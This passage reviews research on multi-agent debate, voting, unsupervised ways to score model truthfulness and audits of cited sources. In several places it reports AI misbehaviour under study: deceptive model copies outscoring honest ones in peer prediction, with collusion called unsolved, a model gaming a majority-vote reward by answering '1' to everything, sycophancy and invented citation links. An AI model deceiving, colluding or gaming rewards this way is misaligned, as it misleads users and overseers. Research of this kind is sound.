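- The more models share a misconception, the less accurate the debate is expected to be.

The theory assumes that once a model has settled on an idea, the question and the other responses have no further effect on its answer. The first two results also describe very large groups, so they may not hold for three models.

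In a test with 11 planted responses, models were more likely to repeat an answer when more of the responses gave it. Debate still beat a single model in most of Estornell and Liu's comparisons. Six copies of GPT-3.5, for example, improved from 80% to 84% on BoolQ. The comparisons don't include a plain majority vote, so the gains may come from combining several answers rather than from discussion.

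Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separate these two causes. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. For each answer it sees from another agent, it adds one ball of the matching colour.

Suppose three of an agent's five balls stand for the right answer, so its belief in that answer is 60%. It then receives one answer from another agent with the same belief. That answer has a 60% chance of being right, which would raise the first agent's belief to 4/6, or about 67%, and a 40% chance of being wrong, which would lower it to 3/6, or 50%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 60%. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. On this account, discussion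 leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged, while a vote raises accuracy whenever the right answer is the most common.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees, which holds for identical agents that all see each other's answers. It also assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. Debate is supposed to work by letting agents recognise a better argument, so the theorem can't show that debate never works. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents update their beliefs.

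### Debate compared with voting

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, one copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the copies' first answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, one copy averaged 62.0%, the best form of debate 69.9%, and the vote 72.4%.

Qwen's gap between debate and voting comes entirely from arithmetic, where debate scored 76% and the vote 99%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. After a third round of debate, arithmetic accuracy fell to 67%, below the 81% that a single copy scored. The urn model doesn't explain a loss that large, so the discussion may have led agents away from right answers.

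Debate did much better when the researchers stopped agents from abandoning a right answer, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. But this method requires an answer key. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, Qwen's average reached about 76%, still no better than the plain vote.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that debate has also shown no reliable advantage in other evaluations. Given the same amount of computation, debate does better than self-consistency at some budgets and worse at others.

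*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much worse result for discussion. Five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the baseline method, GPT-4o read the drafts and picked the best one. In the debate method, agents defended the drafts with opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o picked a winner. The baseline won 82.5% of the time and the debate 13.8%. Two other methods, in which GPT-4o-mini ranked or scored the drafts without any exchange of arguments, won 3.2% and 0.6%.

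These win rates are weak evidence about accuracy. Kaushal and Singh had a reference answer for every question but report only how often each method won, not how often it was right. GPT-4o picked the baseline's answers and also judged which method won, so it may largely have confirmed its own choices. However, it also made the final choice in the debates, so favouritism may not explain the whole gap between the methods. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 68.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

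### When some of the models have read something false

In practice, one model may have read a false web page that the others haven't. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated this with groups of three copies of a model. The researchers gave a false passage to one, two or all three copies, but didn't instruct any of them to deceive. They compared a debate with a vote among three copies that had received the same passages but didn't exchange messages.

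When one copy had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points less accurate for all three models tested. The two copies that hadn't read the passage could outvote the one that had, but in a debate that copy sometimes persuaded them. When two or three copies had read the passage, debate was usually more accurate than the vote, by up to 24 points. Without any false passage, the two methods were about equally accurate.

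The other copies adopted the misinformed copy's answer no more often than that of any other copy that disagreed with them. The misinformed copy had more influence because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. The others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three copies had read the false passage and then voted. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped. These debates used only passages that two models had judged to be misleading, so ordinary errors on web pages may do less harm.

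### Deference to supposed experts

Models can also defer to a claim of expertise. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the other assistant was anonymous, and 16.9% when the prompt described that assistant as a specialist.

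Suppose a model is right on a fraction a of questions, and then changes a fraction h of its right answers and a fraction b of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)b − ah,

so revising helps only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right 90% of the time must change its wrong answers more than nine times as readily as its right ones. In a separate test in which the specialist gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% accuracy. It corrected 70.0% of its errors but also changed 27.7% of its right answers, and lost 19.7 points.

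Disagreement from a specialist lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 points for the five models in the main test. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the specialist label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4 points. When assistants with and without the label gave the same argument, the label made three older models change their answers 4 to 6 points more often, and four newer models 2 points more often on average. In a smaller test without arguments, one of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, hardly ever changed its answer and lost no accuracy.

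The losses are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary debate. Tang and Lin's simulated assistant disagreed with every answer, so when a model was right 90% of the time, the assistant was wrong 90% of the time. Real models often agree with a right answer, so their disagreement is better evidence that an answer is wrong.

### Where discussion helps

The most favourable results come from discussion among different models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room, where they exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The models estimated the number of disks in photographs of a jar, rated papers submitted to a machine learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast the 2026 football World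 Cup.

On all four tasks, the group's consensus was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. For the jars, the mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Showing the models each other's estimates without letting them talk helped less, which suggests that the conversation itself improved accuracy. The World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as a prediction market's, even though the models' training data ended before the draw.

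Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on the two tasks where the researchers tried this. The best single model beat the mixed group on three of the four tasks. That model was Google's for the jars and the football, and Anthropic's for the papers, so someone asking a question wouldn't have known which to choose. Part of the gain from discussion may come from a group's ability to move towards its better members, whereas an average gives a poor estimate full weight.

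These discussions improved the answers, but the models' agreement was almost useless as a sign of accuracy. Of the 750 discussions about papers and sabotage, 749 ended in agreement, so both good and bad answers had unanimous support.

### Comparing answers without a discussion

Another option is to have the models answer separately and then ask one model to compare the answers. The first answers remain independent, and the asker can still see where they differ.

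Rakshit and Flanigan (2025), in *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, tested this on 813 questions with snippets from Google Search. The snippets conflicted on about a quarter of the questions. When asked where the surname Tavarez comes from, three models answered "Portugal and Spain", "The Dominican Republic" and "Spain". Some snippets were about the name's origin, and others were about where it is most common now. This difference was clear from the explanations but would not have been visible in a count of the answers.

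GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and a DeepSeek model each answered every question. Each model then took a turn as the verifier, which chose among the three answers or could write its own if none was satisfactory.

| Method | All questions | Conflicting snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o as verifier | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek as verifier | 57.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude as verifier | 59.3% | 48.8% |

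A second round with Claude raised the overall score to 59.7%. When DeepSeek chose among several of its own answers, it scored 56.5%, so the benefit seems to depend on using different models. The gains are modest, and the scoring required an exact match with the answer key, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Rakshit and Flanigan also report that a majority vote scored 56.3%, but its results match DeepSeek's on all six of their measures. That is unlikely to happen by chance, so the comparison with the best single model is safer.

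A verifier can also lower accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites a study in which a model read a full debate and could overrule the majority. The model overturned more right decisions than wrong ones and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

Comparing smaller pieces of reasoning may work better. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each agent's reasoning into steps and find where the agents diverge. A model then judges which branch has better support at each point. This was up to 5 points more accurate than a majority vote and up to 3 points more accurate than having a model judge the responses directly. The researchers also trained the judging model on cases where the majority had been wrong, which requires known answers. Like a vote, the method can't catch a mistake that every agent makes.

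## Whether answers can be scored without an answer key

A mistake that every model makes may still be detectable, because a model that accepts a false claim might also accept something that contradicts it. Researchers have used such contradictions to look for shared errors. They have also designed rewards that favour honest answers even when nobody can check them.

### Why mixing model families helps so little

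The rate of false agreement between two models, as given earlier, is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on claims from five datasets, taking each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe of its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

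If each model accepts 20% of false claims, which is close to the average for these probes, the first term of the formula is 4% and the second is the correlation multiplied by 0.16. Two models from the same family then both accept a false claim 9.8% of the time (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16), and two from different families do so 8.2% of the time. Two models from the same family would also reach 8.2% if each accepted about 17% of false claims, so lowering each model's rate by about three percentage points reduces shared errors as much as using models from different families.

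The measured difference was even smaller. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, it was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for pairs from one family (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs and datasets ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models can matter a great deal, but comparing pairs this way requires an answer key.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

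Gorbett and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no key. They put a claim and its opposite to two models separately. For example, one claim might be that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the other that it is larger. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and anyone can see this without knowing which number is larger. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement. (Liu's shared-error floor is a different quantity.)

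In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one, so false agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so that model doesn't contradict itself.

Consistent errors go undetected because they look exactly like consistent right answers. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong, but correct models would give the same verdicts if sixty-one were larger. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from the verdicts alone can raise the floor without an assumption about which claims are true.

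A model trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, so its floor can be close to zero however often it is wrong. This makes the floor least useful for the models people would most like to rely on. In the experiments, the floor initially caught 71% to 98% of false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, but much of that came from the models' habit of answering "yes". After the researchers corrected for this habit, the floor caught 30% to 78%. On three of the four datasets with suitable pairs, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were typically false, but the floor could establish only 2% to 11%.

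It also can't identify the remaining errors. The detector described earlier is meant to find them by ranking the claims both models accept, but its AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 on new datasets. On a set of simple factual statements, checking the top tenth of its ranking found 78% of the false agreements when the detector had trained on similar statements, and 38% when it had trained only on other datasets. In 67 of 428 tests on unseen data, its ranking was worse than chance.

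The detector worked as well with one model's internal activity as with both models', so it seems to pick up each model's own signs of error rather than anything specific to shared mistakes. A simpler ranking, based on how close either probe came to changing its verdict, had an AUROC of 0.77 with the second type of probe. This ranking needs no examples of shared errors, but the researchers had trained the probes on claims with known answers.

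### Credit for predicting other answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer for how well it helps predict other people's answers. Economists developed it for surveys and reviews that nobody could verify. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who misunderstands it can't predict the answers of people who understand it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the method to language models.

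Each round has three roles. The source is the model being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model that tries to predict the target's answer. The source's credit is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where both probabilities are the expert's. The credit is positive if seeing the source's answer made the expert expect the target's answer more, and negative if it made the expert expect it less. Every model takes a turn as source with every other model as target, and its score is its average credit.

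Suppose the question is whether Einstein failed mathematics, and the expert gives a 60% chance that any model will answer "yes". If the source answers "yes", the expert raises this to 80%, and if the source answers "no", the expert lowers it to 30%. The source's credit, using natural logarithms, is then:

| | Target answers "yes" | Target answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Source answers "yes" | +0.29 | −0.69 |
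| Source answers "no" | −0.69 | +0.56 |

A model that believes the answer is "no" and shares the expert's expectations assigns a 70% chance to the target agreeing. Its expected credit is 0.18 (0.7 × 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.69) if it honestly answers "no" and −0.40 if it answers "yes". A model that believes the answer is "yes" also has a higher expected credit if it answers honestly.

Qiu and colleagues prove this in general. If the other models answer honestly and the experts report their true probabilities, no model can raise its expected score by lying. No other stable pattern of behaviour gives models a higher expected score, because distorting an answer can't increase the information it carries about other answers.

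The theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a prior, meaning they have the same expectations about how everyone's answers are related. Models trained on different data may not share one. A second theorem allows the priors to differ, provided they are drawn from one population. Honesty is then approximately the best policy if there are enough models and experts, and the number needed rises with how much their priors can differ.

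### When the other models share a misconception

In these theorems, an honest answer reports what the model believes, even if the belief is false. If every model believes that Einstein failed, they all answer "yes" and earn the same credit. If only one model correctly believes that he didn't, its honest "no" earns −0.69 against each of the others, while they earn +0.29 from one another. The only right answer then ranks last, although honesty was still that model's best choice given what it expected.

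Qiu and colleagues found something similar when they told some of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give convincing false answers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies generally scored higher, though the results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. The researchers list collusion as an unsolved problem. A group that shares an honest mistake could have the same effect without colluding.

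The scores also worked much better in some subjects than others. Across topics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular misconceptions seem most likely in general knowledge, which may explain the negative correlation, but the researchers didn't test this.

The training experiment is more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers.

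However, the pairs came from four copies of Llama, and only one had been told to deceive, so most of the answers available to the expert were honest. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model that hadn't been taught to deceive. Peer prediction seems able to restore answers that a model already knows, but this experiment provides no evidence that it can correct a mistaken belief.

Choosing the expert may also require an answer key. In a test on individual answers, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was weakly positive (0.19) when the expert had half a billion parameters and weakly negative (−0.16) when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on a few questions with known answers.

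### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, is a form of peer prediction closely related to the surprisingly popular rule. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. If a share x of respondents give an answer, it scores log(x/y), where y is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions for that share. A second term in the score rewards accurate predictions.

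In the earlier Philadelphia example, 20% of people correctly answered "no", and the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" was 6.6%, so each "no" scores about 1.1. Each "yes" scores about −0.14, because 80% of people gave that answer and the mean prediction was 91.8%.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use this as a training reward against sycophancy, the tendency of a model to adopt a user's stated opinion. They gave a small model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, sampled 64 responses and scored them against each other. When a user stated an opinion, the model changed its answer on 23% of 100 test questions before training and on 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when a user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

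The model's accuracy when no opinion was stated fell two points after training. This fits the researchers' description of the method as targeting the model's belief rather than the correct answer. The reward would be the same if the model reversed every answer, so the method relies on the model being mostly honest at the start. If all 64 responses agree and predict that agreement, they earn no reward, so training can't correct a mistake they all share.

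Other results weaken the case further. Three of five models showed little change on this test. A version that rewarded only the predictions, and ignored which answer each response gave, reduced sycophancy nearly as much. The researchers say their theory can't explain this last result.

### Labels that fit together

A single model can also look for answers that support each other across many questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximisation. Given a large set of claims, the method searches for the "true" and "false" labels that give the highest value of

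αP − I.

P, the sum of the log probabilities, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the search could label every claim "true", because the labels would then be perfectly predictable. The second term penalises this by counting a contradiction whenever two different answers to one question are both labelled "true".

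Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. After each change, it repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

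On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 70B scored as well after this training as after training on the correct labels. This is good evidence that coherence can recover more than popular opinion, since a widely repeated claim may still fit badly with the other things a model has learned. The smaller Llama 8B scored somewhat worse than it did with correct labels, so the method seems to depend on how much the model has already learned.

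The method finds whichever pattern the model can predict most easily, which may not be the one the user wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as "better". The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry suggested that rule. A false belief that fits with the model's other beliefs would be harder to notice than this failure, since the labels would be coherent.

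Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about the same as a version trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another model's reward system, so they don't directly measure how often the assistant was right.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that treats both this method and debate as searches for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under a model. The search uses no labels, but the paper describes the whole training process as semi-supervised. The model's probabilities come from the text it was trained on, so a mistake repeated throughout that text can remain in the answers the search selects.

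### Majority votes as a training reward

Test-time reinforcement learning makes agreement itself the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make responses that earn a reward more likely, and normally the reward depends on a known right answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replace the known answer with a vote:

1. The model gives 64 answers to a question.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
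3. Answers that match the label earn 1 and all others earn 0.
4. The model learns from half of the answers, and the process repeats.

The researchers trained each model on the questions they then tested it on, without giving it the answer key. The table gives the accuracy of a single response before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
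| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Training on one set of problems also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on others, and the trained model's single responses were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues suggest that better answers produce better votes, which provide better labels.

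The method can work even when many labels are wrong. Suppose two of ten answers to a problem are 12, and the rest are eight different numbers, including the right answer, 25. The label is 12, so both answers of 12 wrongly get a reward and 25 wrongly gets none. The other seven answers are wrong and correctly get no reward, so seven of the ten rewards are right. Early in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training on AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

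That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because whenever the label is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward. The effect also depends on wrong answers differing from one another. On a yes-or-no question all wrong answers are the same, so a wrong label makes every reward wrong. The small gains on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, are consistent with this.

Some of the improvement in mathematics probably came from more concise responses rather than better reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71% and cut its average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model may have run out of space on problems it could solve.

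### How agreement can rise without accuracy

In one of the earlier examples, a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Voting usually picks that wrong answer as the label, and training on the label makes it more common. After enough rounds, the model gives the wrong answer every time, so agreement has risen from 40% to 100% while accuracy has fallen from 30% to zero.

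Average accuracy can still improve while this happens. In another earlier example, a vote raised accuracy from 34% to 40% by getting four questions in ten right and the other six wrong. Training a model to always give its most common answer has the same effect. But the model's answers then agree completely on all ten questions, so agreement no longer helps identify the six it gets wrong, and sampling again can't recover the right answers.

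A model trained on many questions can take an even simpler shortcut, which is to give every question the same answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching its own majority answer on about 17,000 contest problems. Its accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did in training with an answer key. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply just as the agreement reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of 1.

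This model scored almost perfectly on the measure it was trained on. If every response to every problem is 1, every response matches the majority. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer has anything to do with the question, and giving one fixed answer is easier than learning to solve hard problems.

The same training on AIME 2024 caused no such fall in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, with only 30 problems, the model soon settled on one answer to each and stopped learning because all its responses then earned the same reward. The chart-reading model that Khanbayov and Kurban trained on its own majority answers also became more consistent while its accuracy fell, so the problem isn't limited to contest mathematics.

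Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with answers to 1% of the problems.
- They took all the labels from the original model, so that the labels didn't change as the model did. Training was then stable and about as effective.
- They used only the third of the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most. The model didn't collapse within three passes through these problems, and it did about as well as a model trained on all the problems with a key.

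The second and third methods need no answer key, but neither can detect when a confident majority is wrong.

### Keeping the right answer among the samples

Two methods aim to keep correct answers from disappearing during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often the leading answer changes, and uses both to decide when to intervene. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards all information about the other answers, and proposes a reward that accounts for the full distribution of answers.

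A common remedy is exploration, meaning an extra reward or penalty that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simplified model of training on one question. If exploration is too weak, training almost always ends with only the answer that was most common at the start. If it is strong enough, several answers remain. But Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by frequency, so a wrong answer that starts as the most common stays the most common.

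In their experiment on MATH-500, adding a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was right. But it made a single response less likely to be right than with the ordinary majority reward. The bonus therefore helps someone who has another way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that can check it.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to the training itself. It describes how rewarding a popular false answer increases that answer's share of the vote each round, and it uses external tools to test answers before they become labels. A tool can check a sum by recalculating it, but checking whether Einstein failed mathematics requires his school records.

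## How often cited pages support the claims

When an answer depends on a record, such as Einstein's school reports, a citation can take the reader to it. This helps only if the cited page exists and supports the claim. Researchers have checked many thousands of cited pages to see how often both are true. Most links work, but estimates of how often the pages support the claims range from about 25% to almost 90%.

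### Dead links and invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems gave in answer to a shared set of 100 research questions. A link can fail because the page has since gone offline or because the model made up the address. The researchers separated the two cases as follows:

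1. A program requests the page. An error message or a failed connection counts as a link that doesn't work, except for one error code that sites often use to block automated visitors.
2. The program looks up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it has none, the address counts as invented.

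The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Not working | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The archive test can overcount or undercount invented addresses. A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented, and so does a real address with one wrong character. An invented address counts as working if the site redirects it to another page. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. That is reasonable for links that don't work, because some of the blocked pages they left out may be dead, but less convincing for invented addresses, because gaps in the archive inflate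 that rate.

Gaps in the archive probably don't explain the results for four of the OpenAI models, though. About 109 of their links failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If those pages had existed and then gone offline, the archive should have had copies of at least a few. The researchers suggest that these models generated the addresses rather than copying them from search results.

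The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the ordinary models did on average. The difference therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

The study reports 53,090 addresses for its first set of questions, but the ten systems account for only 23,269 of them. The rest seem to come from systems that the researchers left out of the analysis. A second set has 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, of which 8.2% didn't work. The researchers took all of these addresses from the output of the search tools, which can include pages that the model never cited, so the 8.2% mostly measures how often search tools return dead pages.

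### Having models repair their own links

Dead and invented links are easy to fix because a program can detect them without understanding the claim. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests an address and looks it up in the archive. The models answered 435 questions and could replace any links that failed. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

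In a fuller breakdown of the final links, GPT-5.1 does slightly worse, with 0.6% of its links dead and another 1.8% probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers used a real browser to open 600 such links from an earlier test, 11% were dead. A similar rate here would add one or two percentage points to each model's share of dead links, but the improvement would still be large.

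How well the tool works also depends on the model. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept returning links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links didn't work. The tool tests only whether a page exists, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the claim.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues' test of 14 models used 130 research questions. The table gives results for seven of the eleven leading models.

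| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all eleven models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Three other models, all open-weight, did worse. Their cited pages supported 24% to 51% of the claims, and they often failed to produce a report with citations. A quick look at a source is therefore a poor way to check a claim, because a page on the right subject often lacks the specific fact.

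Newer models weren't clearly better. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

### Why support fell as models searched more

The table shows how far support fell when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported claims | Claude Opus 4.6, supported claims |
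|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4's decline is much too large to be due to chance. Claude's decline is less certain because the samples seem to be small. For example, its scores at 50 calls match 48 working links, 48 relevant pages and 30 supported claims out of 49.

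Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, give some support for the explanation that the models were overloaded with material. They studied three open-source research systems in which some agents search, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They checked each agent's sentences against the material that agent had been given. Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In one system, AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

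Many of these mistakes were lost citations rather than made-up facts. AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of its errors were claims that its material didn't support. In the rest, it relied on uncited notes or failed to pass on the right citations. Instructing the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes raised the share of fully supported claims by about five percentage points. The automatic labels behind these figures matched human judgments on only 76% of 50 sentences, so the breakdown is approximate.

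### How the method could understate support

Some of the failures that Onweller and colleagues counted may come from how they matched claims to pages. If a citation follows three sentences, their program applies it to all three, unless the earlier ones have their own citations. A citation meant only for the last sentence would then count as one success and two failures. This lowers scores most for models that put one citation at the end of a long paragraph.

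The program also scores each cited page separately. If it takes two pages to work out George Harrison's age, as in the earlier example, both citations would fail. A model that has read more pages may combine them more often, which could explain part of the decline as models search more.

Long pages are another possible problem. For the relevance check, the judging model was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page (roughly 800 words). The study doesn't mention a limit for the support check, but if there was one, any fact further down the page would have counted as missing. The judge also had to mark a claim as unsupported when the support was uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often its judgments were correct.

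These choices all lower the scores, so the true level of support is probably higher than the table shows. They are less likely to explain a gap as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, since every model went through the same procedure.

### Why other audits give different rates

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. They counted a citation as accurate if the cited page supported the statement. Accuracy ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary search to 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode. So more searching doesn't always mean worse citations, although the two products may differ in other ways.

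They also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. It was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to believe, because nearly all the accurate citations would have to be on statements that the judge considered irrelevant. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements, of which the judge considered seven relevant to the question. If 97.5% of relevant statements had no support, almost none of the seven in a typical answer would have any. Yet a typical answer also had about six citations, and 58% of them were accurate.

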